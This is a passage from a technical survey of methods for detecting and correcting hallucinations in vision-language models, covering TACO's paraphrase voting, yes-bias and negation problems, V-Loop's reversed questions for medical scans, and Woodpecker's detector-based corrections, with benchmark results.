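| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5% → 28.8% | 51.1% → 49.0% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9% → 37.1% | 61.9% → 59.0% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8% → 28.4% | 63.3% → 61.9% | 0.98 | 0.76 |

By these estimates, TACO removed half of LLaVA's inventions but only about a quarter of Qwen's. Qwen had fewer to begin with, and they seem to have been harder to remove. For LLaVA, both CLOSE and the training method from Han and colleagues did better at similar coverage, leaving inventions in only about 10% of descriptions. TACO also checks attributes and relations, which this part of AMBER doesn't score.

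The results on POPE are more mixed. Its questions are already single yes-or-no questions, so TACO skips splitting and rewriting, and the helper only paraphrases. The table shows accuracy and acceptance rates (calculated from accuracy and F1) for the probability version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the helper.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
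| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 83.5% → 89.3% | 74% → 82% | 7% → 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 79.6% → 84.8% | 74% → 82% | 15% → 13% |
| CogVLM2, random | 88.5% → 86.4% | 81% → 73% | 4% → 1% |
| CogVLM2, adversarial | 84.8% → 84.8% | 81% → 73% | 11% → 3% |

TACO made CogVLM2 less likely to accept an object as present. In the adversarial setting, the gain on absent objects offset the loss on present ones. In the random setting, the model had already accepted few absent objects, so TACO had fewer errors to correct than right answers it could turn wrong. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's probabilities for the original image and a distorted copy and asks no checking questions, raised CogVLM2's score to 90.0% in the random setting.

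Much of LLaVA's gain on POPE has little to do with paraphrasing. Without that step, its accuracy in the random setting still rose from 83.5% to 89.0%, even though the check then used essentially the same question as the baseline. One likely reason is that the researchers sampled the baseline answers instead of always taking the most likely one, which added random noise. In Wu and colleagues' smaller sample, the same model scored 93% in this setting with no check. Paraphrasing contributed more in the adversarial setting, where it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 81.7% to 84.9% with Claude 3 Sonnet as the helper.

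On the 96 open questions of MMHal-Bench, LLaVA's average score rose from 1.85 to 2.53, while CogVLM2's fell from 2.71 to 2.59. Liu and colleagues suggest that the helper can do harm when the original model is already capable of answering. This is plausible because a helper that rewrites a correct answer without seeing the image can make it vaguer or leave out details. But CogVLM2 also had many errors to fix, since GPT-4o, the judge, found hallucinations in 53% of its original answers and 51% of its answers after the check. A slightly lower score with slightly fewer hallucinations would fit answers that had become less informative, though on 96 questions both changes could be chance.

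The helper rewrites nothing on POPE, so rewriting can't explain CogVLM2's loss there. The helper's paraphrases can't explain it either, because CogVLM2 scored even lower without them (86.4%, against 87.4% with Claude 3 Sonnet's paraphrases). Something else in how TACO asks or scores the questions must make CogVLM2 less likely to answer "yes".

### From too many yeses to too many noes

CogVLM2 improved most on HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 yes-or-no questions designed to expose such errors. Its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.9% with Claude 3 Sonnet as the helper, and LLaVA's rose from 49.6% to 55.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the improvement came from correcting a bias toward answering "yes". LLaVA had answered "yes" 12 percentage points too often, and voting reduced the excess to zero. CogVLM2 went from answering "yes" 17 points too often to 7 points too rarely, and the share of its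 errors that were wrong "yes" answers fell from 68% to 41%.

CogVLM2's answers were still more balanced between "yes" and "no" than before, but a check that answers "no" too often deletes true claims. Training can overcorrect in the same way. *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a benchmark of paired images and questions, and that training on preferred and rejected answers made them favour "no".

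The bias also depends on the test. In the POPE runs above, unaided LLaVA leaned towards "no", answering "yes" to only about 40% of questions when "yes" was correct for half of them. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) finds that yes-bias occurs in many kinds of yes-or-no tasks and that researchers have barely studied its causes beyond pointing to unbalanced training data.

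Paraphrasing can reduce yes-bias only if some wordings get a "no". *PSF-Med* (2026) gives examples from MedGemma 4B, a medical model, on chest X-rays. The model answered "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but "no" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?", which means the same thing. Casual wording tended to get a "yes" and formal wording a "no", although one of the five published examples shows the reverse. If other models behave like this, a helper that writes formal paraphrases would make the check stricter without improving the model's ability to interpret images.

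The choice of helper does matter on HallusionBench. Replacing Claude 3 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised LLaVA's accuracy by 4.4 points with the probability version and lowered CogVLM2's by 4.6.

### Questions with "no" in them

Asking the opposite question could reveal yes-bias, since a model that says "yes" to both a statement and its denial has contradicted itself, but many models can't handle the denial. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA and CogVLM2 often misread questions such as "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. They give no error rates, but a larger test supports their finding. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 7,379 negated questions, each with two possible answers, and the models scored much lower than on the original questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose.

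Newer open models still do poorly on the same test. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report scores of 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 65.1% for InternVL3-8B and 51.0% for Qwen3-VL-2B, where guessing would give 50%. They also tried telling the models to drop the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. This helped both InternVL3 models they tested but lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score to 29.8%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often answered the positive question without switching to the other option. Their own method, which gives the model a short strategy for each type of negated question, raised InternVL3-8B's score to 79.1%.

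TACO avoids the problem by having the helper remove "not" and "no" from every question, even if this reverses the meaning. If the draft contains the claim "There are no people on the beach", the vision-language model gets the question "Are there people on the beach?", and a "no" confirms the claim. The vision-language model never has to process a negation, but the helper must reverse the answer when it revises the draft.

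### Errors that survive every wording

Voting corrects errors that the model makes under a minority of wordings. Suppose each of nine paraphrases independently has the same chance of drawing a wrong answer. If that chance is 30%, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but if it is 70%, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time, which is worse than asking once. At 100%, all nine paraphrases draw the same wrong answer, and that answer gets a confidence of 1.

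Liu and colleagues found that answers disagreed more on POPE questions where the majority answer was wrong than on those where it was right. With 3,000 questions in each setting, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show how many wrong answers were unanimous, and paraphrasing can't detect those.

Results from paraphrased questions are also far from independent. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests eight ways to ask for an object's colour. Across three open models, a reworded question gave the same result as the original 93.9% of the time. All eight versions agreed in 81.7% of cases, compared with about 64% if the seven rewordings varied independently, so an extra paraphrase often only repeats the others' results.

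Tests with visual illusions show that a model can be consistently wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked pairs of opposite questions about classic illusions and altered versions of them, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different. GPT-5 answered 92.3% of the pairs consistently but got both answers right in only 61.2%, so about a third of its consistent pairs were wrong. It was right on 91.7% of the original illusions but only 4.5% of those altered to reverse the correct answer. It seems to have remembered the textbook answer, and rewording the question will not correct that. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a more basic problem, giving the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of pairs.

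Every TACO paraphrase is a yes-or-no question, so any error that comes from this format affects all of them. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took open questions that models had answered correctly and rewrote them as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got at least one of the new versions wrong for more than 15% of the questions. In a separate breakdown for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions about counting and spatial relations were affected most. About 12% of the model's attention went to the relevant part of the image for yes-or-no questions, compared with 19% for open ones.

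The 15% overstates the problem with yes-or-no questions, because it includes failures on the multiple-choice versions and leaves out questions that a model gets right only in yes-or-no form. But when Fan and colleagues shifted attention back to the relevant region, yes-or-no accuracy rose by 1.3 points on GQA and 2.0 points on a harder set, so the format seems to cause some errors.

Taking the majority answer may be no better than asking once, even when rewording the question changes many answers. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed 5% to 22% of the models' answers about how suspicious a mammogram looked and 3% to 38% of those about breast density. Most changes were from one wrong option to another, and no model's accuracy rose by more than 1.8 points. Similarly, in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), models that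 read tissue slides changed 8% to 23% of their answers with no detectable change in accuracy. For such models, showing the disagreement to a doctor may be better than settling it by vote.

### Are the questions or the answers the weak point?

A badly written question can make the check fail even when the model reads the image correctly. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) audited both the writing and the answering of questions in a procedure very similar to TACO's. The researchers wanted to help people who can't see an image, including blind users, decide whether to trust a model's explanation of its answer. GPT-4o turns the explanation into questions for which "yes" confirms a visual detail, then answers them from the image. The explanation's score is the share of "yes" answers.

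TACO's prompt shows GPT-4o which kinds of questions to avoid. If the explanation is that a cyclist wears a helmet for safety on a busy street, "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?" is a good question. "Is the person wearing the helmet because they are concerned about head injuries?" is a bad one, because a photograph can't show motives. Asking about a safety vest is also bad, because the explanation doesn't mention one.

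Three experts examined 210 questions from 100 explanations. They judged that 95.2% of the questions were properly based on the explanation and the image, and that GPT-4o answered 95.0% of the answerable ones correctly. Writing the questions and answering them therefore failed about equally often, with about ten bad questions and ten wrong answers.

The audit covers the questions GPT-4o wrote, not the claims it missed. About two questions per explanation is few for texts that usually run to several sentences. The audit also combines true and false details, so the 95% doesn't determine *f*. On a separate set of 100 examples, the automatic scores agreed only moderately with two experts' judgements of whether explanations matched their images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5, compared with 0.68 between the experts.

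TACO's answers are probably less reliable than its questions. Claude writes the questions, but the model that made the mistakes answers them. In Han and colleagues' hand check, LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate on attributes and relations was far higher than the 5% of bad questions in the GPT-4o audit, and a better question writer can't do much to lower that error rate.

Some answers also shouldn't go through this kind of check. *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models* (Chang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to sort each request before checking. If the request is about what the image shows, GPT-3.5 writes sub-questions and the original model answers them. If it calls for reasoning, such as working out a person's job, the original model answers again step by step. In both cases GPT-3.5 then corrects the first answer. The table shows how much sorting contributed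 for InstructBLIP on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding.

| Treatment | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 33.7% | 31.2% |
| Sorted requests | 37.6% | 35.9% |
| Sub-questions for everything | 38.9% | 25.5% |
| Step-by-step answers for everything | 28.3% | 38.4% |

Sub-questions improved answers about what was visible but made reasoning worse than it was with no check. A list of confirmed objects doesn't establish that a man in a field is a farmer, and a correct answer can become wrong if that conclusion is rejected because no single question confirms it. GPT-3.5 sorted only 33 of 1,000 requests wrongly, so this mistake is fairly easy to avoid.

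## V-Loop reverses medical questions

Many questions about medical scans link a finding to a location, so a checker can give the model either one and ask for the other. *V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) uses this to check answers from medical vision-language models. Suppose a user asks for the location of a pneumothorax (air trapped beside a lung, which can make the lung collapse) and the model answers "left upper lung". V-Loop then prompts the model to name the abnormality in the left upper lung. If the model answers "pneumothorax", V-Loop accepts the original answer. If it names something else, V-Loop flags the original answer as a hallucination.

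V-Loop detects errors but does not correct them, whereas LogicCheckGPT and TACO rewrite the text after checking it. V-Loop's reversed question couldn't supply a correction. If the model replies "nodule", that describes the left upper lung, and the doctor still doesn't know where the pneumothorax is. The mismatch also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong, so someone has to look at the scan.

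### Swapping the finding and the place

V-Loop needs two units of meaning, one from the question (here "pneumothorax") and one from the answer ("left upper lung"). The checking question contains the unit from the answer and asks for the unit from the question.

A text model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, writes the checking question without seeing the image. It also assigns a category, such as "abnormality" or "organ", to the unit the question asks for. Without this label, the question might be "What is located in the left upper lung?", and a model could correctly answer "a rib". The vision-language model answers the checking question from the image. DeepSeek then scores how well the meaning of that answer matches the expected one, from 0 to 1. The loop closes only if the score is exactly 1.

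Some questions have no second unit to exchange. If a user asks what kind of scan this is and the model says "CT", no sensible question about CT leads back to the original one. In these cases, V-Loop rewords the original question and checks whether the model gives the same answer. The table gives simple cases.

| Question | Answer | Checking question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the pneumothorax? | Left upper lung | What abnormality is in the left upper lung? | Pneumothorax |
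| What is abnormal in the liver? | A cyst | Which organ contains the cyst? | Liver |
| What kind of scan is this? | CT | The same question, reworded | CT |
| Is there fluid around the lung? | Yes | The same question, reworded | Yes |

The reworded questions are a weaker test. They are much like TACO's paraphrases, but with only one new wording, and they also miss errors that the model repeats when a question is reworded.

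### A reversed question needs a single answer

V-Loop can reject a correct answer when a finding can occur in more than one place, or a place can have more than one finding. Checking a square by taking the square root has the same problem. The square of −3 is 9, but the usual square root of 9 is 3, so the check would reject a correct calculation. Halving is a good way to check doubling because every number has only one double and one half.

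Researchers who reverse questions for other purposes explicitly require each reversed question to have exactly one correct answer. The prompt in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (2024) states this rule. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a similar rule and lets the question writer add context if the question would otherwise be ambiguous. V-Loop's category labels rule out some unwanted answers, but they can't distinguish between two abnormalities in the same part of a lung.

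A second abnormality can therefore cause V-Loop to flag a correct answer. If the left upper lung contains both a pneumothorax and a nodule, and the model is equally likely to name either, this will happen half the time. Naming both may not help, since the answer passes only if DeepSeek judges the match perfect. LogicCheckGPT can tolerate a few such mismatches because it averages over several reversed questions, while V-Loop relies on just one.

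V-Loop can also accept a wrong answer when the diagnosis is common. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" for 40% of the chest X-ray regions it is asked about, whatever they show. If it puts a patient's pneumonia in the wrong part of the lung, the reversed question will still get the expected answer about 40% of the time. A rare finding would be much less likely to match by chance, so the check is likely to be least reliable for the diagnoses that models name most often.

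The user's question can make V-Loop more likely to accept a wrong answer. When someone asks where the pneumothorax is, its presence is usually not in doubt, and the likely error is the location. The checking question gives the model that location and asks it to name the finding. A model that has recognised a pneumothorax somewhere in the image might name it for any region, and V-Loop would then accept the wrong location.

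In *PROVE*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake that could pass in this way. They asked four models which half of the brain was abnormal in an MRI scan. The lesion was on the patient's left, which by radiological convention appears on the right of the picture. Three of the models answered "right". If V-Loop asked one of them what was abnormal in the right hemisphere, it would probably look at the right of the picture again and find the lesion. Zhou and colleagues didn't run V-Loop, but they argue that checks of this kind tend to reinforce an error when the model systematically misinterprets the image.

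### Reusing attention to the image

V-Loop also makes the model rely on much the same parts of the image for both answers. A vision-language model divides an image into pieces, and its attention weights determine how much each piece contributes as the model processes a word. V-Loop averages the weights from the original question and answer, then adds a fraction of that average to the weights for the checking question:

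*Ā* = (1 / *LHN*) Σ *A*

*Â* = *A*′ + α*Ā*

Here *A* holds the weights that one text token gives to the pieces of the image in one attention head (a unit within a layer that calculates its own weights) while the model handles the original question and answer. The sum covers all *L* layers, all *H* heads and all *N* text tokens. *A*′ holds the corresponding weights for the checking question, and *Â* holds the combined weights. Jin, Liao and Xia set α to 0.7, which scales the old average to 70% of its original size.

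The weights then have to sum to one again. According to the paper, V-Loop does this with softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares of a total. But applying softmax to weights that are already shares would make them nearly equal. With 1,000 tokens, a token with half of the attention would end up with less than 0.2%. Dividing the new weights by their total would have the effect the paper describes, so the code may well do that instead.

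Jin, Liao and Xia reuse attention because the model might otherwise look at an unrelated part of the image, give an irrelevant answer and break the loop even when the original answer was correct. They say reusing attention reduces these false alarms. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) offers some support from questions about text in photographs. The models it examined paid similarly strong attention to the right region whether their answers were right or wrong. If medical models behave the same way, reusing their attention would keep the check focused on the relevant evidence.

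Medical models often don't attend to the relevant part of an image. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, worked with three doctors to create about 28,000 questions about marked regions of medical images, then measured how closely the attention of eight medical models matched those regions. All eight models' attention matched the marked regions less closely on medical images than on everyday photographs. If a model attends to the wrong region when it first answers, V-Loop directs its attention there again for the second answer. The two answers then agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

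Reusing the model's attention from its first answer can hide an error even when the model attended to the right place. Suppose it attends to a pneumothorax in the right lung but writes "left". The checking question then names the left lung, where a fresh look might find nothing. But V-Loop directs the model's attention back to the right lung, where it detects the pneumothorax, and the wrong answer passes the check.

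Reusing attention helped a little overall. With Lingshu-7B, a medical model, turning it off lowered V-Loop's main score from 70.00 to 66.79 on one set of open questions and from 71.93 to 69.98 on another. That suggests the benefits outweighed the extra shared errors on these questions, but the scores don't show whether V-Loop accepted more true answers or fewer false ones. Most of V-Loop's advantage came from the new question. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, the scores fell to 56.89 and 55.04.

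A rival method, *VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses attention in almost the opposite way. It hides the 10% of image tokens that get the most attention in selected layers and checks how the answers change. Chen and colleagues found that this worked better than hiding random tokens, as one would expect if changes in a model's answers after evidence is hidden help show whether it was using any.

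### How Jin, Liao and Xia scored the check

The main experiments used three sets of questions about medical images. VQA-RAD has 451 test questions, VQA-Med-2019 has 500, and the English part of SLAKE has 1,061. Each set includes both open and yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, and a general one, InternVL3-8B. V-Loop did not require further training for any of these models.

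To label each answer right or wrong, they used GREEN, a language model trained to evaluate radiology reports. GREEN compares an answer with the reference answer and calculates

GREEN score = matched findings / (matched findings + errors)

Any answer with a GREEN score below 1 counts as a hallucination. GREEN also treats missing findings as errors, so an incomplete answer can be labeled a hallucination even if it contains no false statements.

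GREEN's labels seem good enough for radiology. In *UniVRSE*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) manually checked 100 of its verdicts on VQA-RAD answers and found 93 correct. On pathology images, which V-Loop's tests didn't include, 76 of 100 were correct. Random labelling errors would pull every method's score slightly towards chance, but errors that are more common in one kind of answer could favour a particular method.

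The main metric is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means every wrong answer ranks above every right one.

If a check only passes or fails each answer, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. An AUC of 70% could therefore mean that the check accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, or 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

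### Better on open questions than on all questions

The table gives each AUC first for open questions and then for all questions. RadFlag samples extra answers and measures how many agree with the original. Semantic entropy also samples extra answers, but measures how much their meanings vary.

| Model and questions | V-Loop | Semantic entropy | RadFlag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, VQA-RAD | 66.32 / 60.30 | 63.33 / 56.65 | 62.91 / 58.69 |
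| MedGemma, VQA-Med-2019 | 66.02 / 63.28 | 61.88 / 60.91 | 64.91 / 62.95 |
| MedGemma, SLAKE | 61.87 / 59.31 | 60.90 / 56.84 | 59.18 / 59.56 |
| Lingshu, VQA-RAD | 70.00 / 50.04 | 52.40 / 50.96 | 51.90 / 51.55 |
| Lingshu, VQA-Med-2019 | 71.93 / 65.66 | 51.80 / 51.90 | 55.24 / 55.91 |
| Lingshu, SLAKE | 67.68 / 59.79 | 50.58 / 50.89 | 53.29 / 52.52 |
| InternVL3, VQA-RAD | 68.20 / 60.98 | 61.26 / 60.04 | 67.06 / 63.99 |
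| InternVL3, VQA-Med-2019 | 72.86 / 70.55 | 66.18 / 66.35 | 67.69 / 70.25 |
| InternVL3, SLAKE | 59.97 / 56.04 | 58.24 / 60.61 | 64.93 / 62.12 |

V-Loop had the highest AUC in eight of the nine comparisons on open questions. RadFlag beat it by about five points on SLAKE with InternVL3. V-Loop's lead was largest with Lingshu on VQA-RAD, where it scored 70.00 against 52.40 for semantic entropy. VQA-RAD has only 200 open questions, so if about half of the answers were wrong, the margin of error on an AUC of 70 is about seven points either way. The lead over semantic entropy is much too large to be due to chance, but V-Loop's one-point lead over RadFlag with InternVL3 could easily be.

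Across all questions, V-Loop came first in only five of the nine comparisons, and with Lingshu on VQA-RAD its AUC was 50.04, about the same as chance. Jin, Liao and Xia explain that yes-or-no questions often lack a second unit, so V-Loop has to reword them. That can't fully explain the score. If V-Loop's verdicts on the yes-or-no questions were simply no better than chance, its verdicts on the open questions would still keep the overall AUC above 50. V-Loop must have ranked some correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones, for instance by flagging correct yes-or-no answers more often than wrong open ones.

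The split between open and yes-or-no questions is only a rough guide to how well reversal works. Many open questions in VQA-Med-2019 are about the type of scan or the direction of view, and V-Loop rewords those too rather than reversing them. The main results don't separate reversed questions from reworded ones, so the AUC for reversal alone could be higher or lower than the AUC for open questions.

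### Two samples or ten

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed semantic entropy for text. It groups sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of each group. If ten equally weighted answers all put a pneumothorax in the left upper lung, *H* is 0. If seven say left and three say right, it is about 0.61. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. A low value shows only that it is consistent, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the method doesn't catch errors a model makes every time.

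Earlier work used ten samples per question for short answers, but Jin, Liao and Xia ran semantic entropy and RadFlag with only two, to keep the amount of computation close to V-Loop's. Two answers can only agree or disagree, so they give a rough measure of how much a model's answers vary.

More samples don't seem to help with Lingshu. Chen, Ma and colleagues used ten samples on the same VQA-RAD questions, also with GREEN labels, and semantic entropy still scored only 50.37 on the open questions and 50.92 on all of them. Lingshu probably repeats many of its mistakes, in which case asking a reversed question has an advantage over repeating the original.

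On MedGemma, however, V-Loop's small lead might disappear if semantic entropy had its usual number of samples. With ten samples, Liao and colleagues measured 71.87 for semantic entropy on the open VQA-RAD questions and 67.93 on SLAKE's, while V-Loop scored 66.32 and 61.87 on the same sets. The scores aren't strictly comparable because Liao and colleagues used a different automatic method to label the answers.

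Jin, Liao and Xia left a stronger competitor, VASE, out of their main comparison because it requires too much computation. VASE calculates semantic entropy for both the original image and a distorted copy, which shows whether the answers depend on what the image contains. They included it in a separate experiment on VQA-Med-2019, where VASE alone beat V-Loop alone in four of six comparisons. With MedGemma, for example, VASE scored 70.92 on open questions and V-Loop scored 66.02.

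Adding V-Loop to VASE raised the AUC on open questions to 73.51 for MedGemma, 76.01 for Lingshu and 78.14 for InternVL3, higher than either method reached alone. The two seem to catch partly different errors, as might be expected, since VASE measures how unsure the model is and V-Loop tests one particular answer.

VIHD has the best results so far for Lingshu on VQA-RAD, at 73.13 on open questions and 71.58 on all questions. Unlike V-Loop, it keeps most of its accuracy when the test includes yes-or-no questions. But VIHD samples ten ordinary answers and ten more with part of the image hidden, which takes about 11.6 seconds per question on a powerful graphics processor. V-Loop needs only one extra answer from the vision-language model, plus the calls to DeepSeek.

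### The question writer and the model both matter

Lingshu's AUC on open VQA-RAD questions was 70.00 when DeepSeek wrote the checking questions, 68.81 when GPT-4o wrote them and 64.18 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The six-point drop from DeepSeek to Gemini is almost twice what attention reuse added on the same questions. Jin, Liao and Xia still take the results as a sign that V-Loop is robust, since all three scores are well above chance. V-Loop is also less self-contained than they suggest, because a good score depends on an outside model to write the questions, and an outside model judges the answers too.

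V-Loop also needs access to the vision-language model's internals, because it changes the attention weights. Hospitals that use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have this access. They could still reverse the questions, but they would lose the few points that attention reuse adds.

A different model can also do the checking. PROVE combines several kinds of checks and chooses among them according to the question, much as V-Loop chooses between reversing and rewording. When GPT-5.4 checked answers from Claude Opus 4.6, the AUC was 84.4%, compared with 64.8% when Claude checked its own answers. In the same study, LogicCheckGPT scored only 54.7% across all four models even with GPT-5.4 as the checker, so using an outside model doesn't make every kind of loop work well.

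V-Loop did notably worse on weaker models such as LLaVA-Med-v1.5-7B. Jin, Liao and Xia attribute this to too many mistakes in both the original answer and the check. That is plausible, since a model can't check its answer with a reversed question it can't answer. But the model's errors may still be detectable in other ways. In Liao and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy with ten samples reached 72.90 for a LLaVA-Med model on the open VQA-RAD questions. A weak model that guesses will often give different answers when asked the same question again, even if it can't answer the reversed one.

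## Woodpecker lets other vision models answer the questions

In V-Loop, an outside model writes the checking questions, but the model under test still answers them. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) had already used outside models for the answers too. It bases its questions on the draft, and an object detector and a separate question-answering model answer them from the image. If these models make different mistakes from the one that wrote the draft, they should seldom confirm details it made up.

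### From one tire to two

One of the paper's examples is a picture of an elephant on a dirt ground. The draft mentions a blue bag and "a tire" nearby, but the picture shows two tires. Woodpecker has five stages:

1. GPT-3.5, which can't see the image, lists the main objects in the draft, here an elephant, a bag and a tire.
2. A template asks about each object: "Is there any tire in the image? How many are there?" GPT-3.5 adds questions about the colours, actions and positions that the draft mentions.
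3. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a word or phrase and draws a box around each match, finds two tires. BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model, answers GPT-3.5's questions.
4. The system turns the answers into statements, such as that there are two tires, and attaches the coordinates of each box.
5. GPT-3.5 receives the draft and the statements, changes "a tire" to "two tires" and adds the coordinates after the words.

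A simple yes-or-no loop would have missed this error, because the right answer to "Is there a tire?" is yes. The boxes also show a reader where to look, one towards the lower right of the picture and the other in the bottom left corner. But if the detector draws two boxes around one tire, the count will be wrong, and GPT-3.5 is instructed to make the text match the count.

Counting is one of the things Woodpecker does best. Yin and colleagues tested it on four parts of MME, a benchmark with two questions per image, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it answers both correctly. A perfect model scores 200, one that always answers "yes" scores 50, and random guessing averages 75.

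| Model | Existence | Count | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 195 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 78 → 155 | 53 → 55 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100 → 183 | 62 → 163 | 65 → 122 | 53 → 60 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 102 → 200 | 73 → 132 | 67 → 145 | 58 → 78 |
| Otter | 185 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 118 → 165 | 50 → 52 |

Three of the four models still scored below random guessing on position questions after the correction. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 can't work them out from coordinates. A short program could compare two bounding boxes to decide which object is further left, but the boxes wouldn't show whether a man is holding a cup or just standing behind it.

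### The corrected answers are mostly the detector's

On POPE, the four models had very different answering tendencies before Woodpecker's corrections but gave almost the same answers afterward. The counts below are calculated from the published scores for 300 questions in the adversarial setting.

| Model | Present objects accepted, of 150 | Absent objects accepted, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 127 → 116 | 57 → 24 |
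| MiniGPT-4 | 62 → 120 | 47 → 23 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 145 → 119 | 126 → 26 |
| Otter | 137 → 119 | 87 → 20 |

After correction, each model accepted about 79% of present objects and 16% of absent ones, regardless of its original answers. Those rates are probably close to Grounding DINO's own, since GPT-3.5 mostly copies the detector's result. Correction helped MiniGPT-4 a lot, because it had denied more than half of the objects that were present. A loop that only deletes claims could not have restored those objects.

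The same copying can hurt a model that is better than the detector. In the popular setting, the corrected models accepted 76% to 81% of present objects and 11% to 15% of absent ones. In the SAVAA results, the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B accepted about 91% of present objects and 14% of absent ones without any check. The images differ, but letting the 2023 detector decide the answers would probably make Qwen3-VL-8B miss more objects, with little benefit.

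Answers from other vision models also did not clearly beat self-questioning on the older models. With Woodpecker, mPLUG-Owl reached 81.00% accuracy in the adversarial setting and MiniGPT-4 reached 82.33%. With LogicCheckGPT, which has the model answer its own reversed questions, they reached 82.00% and 82.67% on samples of the same size. This is only a rough comparison because the models' unaided scores differ between the two experiments, especially for MiniGPT-4.

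To test whole descriptions, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4V rate the responses to 10 requests. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points out of 10. Ratings for detail rose by up to 2.4 points, but some of that increase came from the added box coordinates. GPT-4V rated the elephant description 9 for detail instead of 6 and cited the boxes as the reason. The test didn't count how many true statements the rewriting removed.

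### What detectors get wrong

Woodpecker uses Grounding DINO to check for objects that may not be in the image. But the detector often draws boxes when nothing in the image matches the text, according to *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024). Even the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" produced several boxes. These false boxes tend to cover large parts of the image.

*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) describes the same weakness. Grounding DINO worked well when the researchers knew that the object was present, but otherwise tended to produce false detections. They replaced it with OWLv2, another detector, which missed more objects instead. A stricter confidence threshold also reduces false detections but causes more misses. With its default threshold, Woodpecker rejected most absent objects on POPE, but also about a fifth of the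 present ones.

Detectors also rely on context. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles, some with parts missing, and found that popular detectors reported seeing the missing parts where they would normally be. Language models make a similar error when they add a sink that isn't there to a description of a kitchen, so a detector's errors are not fully independent of the draft's.

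Newer detectors have not solved this problem. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on images from which an essential part of an object has been removed. OWLv2 and another detector, YOLOE, were no better than vision-language models at telling whether the part was there. YOLOE almost never detected a part that had been removed, but it also missed many parts in the original images. Even with its confidence threshold lowered to 0.01, it found only about 70% of the parts in those original images.

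These detectors accept any words as a query, but they can miss objects that a draft mentions. In *DASH* (2025), most of OWLv2's errors came from a few kinds of object. Some were small or blurred, but the detector also missed pots and taps that were clearly visible. The label "glasses" caused confusion because it could mean eyewear or drinking glasses. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) also shows Grounding DINO missing some of the odd objects that researchers had inserted into street photographs, but the query was only "object on the street", and naming the object might have helped.

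### Four queries for one clock

Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV) guards against a single stray box by running several queries. To check a clock, it asks the detector OWL-ViT for "clock", "a photo of clock", "an image containing clock" and "clock in the scene". It averages the best matching score from each query to get *M*, then tests whether the four best boxes fall in the same place:

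*R* = ρ × *u* × *d*

final score = √(*M* × *R*)

Here ρ is the share of queries whose boxes belong to the largest overlapping group, *u* is the average overlap within that group, and *d* measures how much better the best box in each query is than the second-best.

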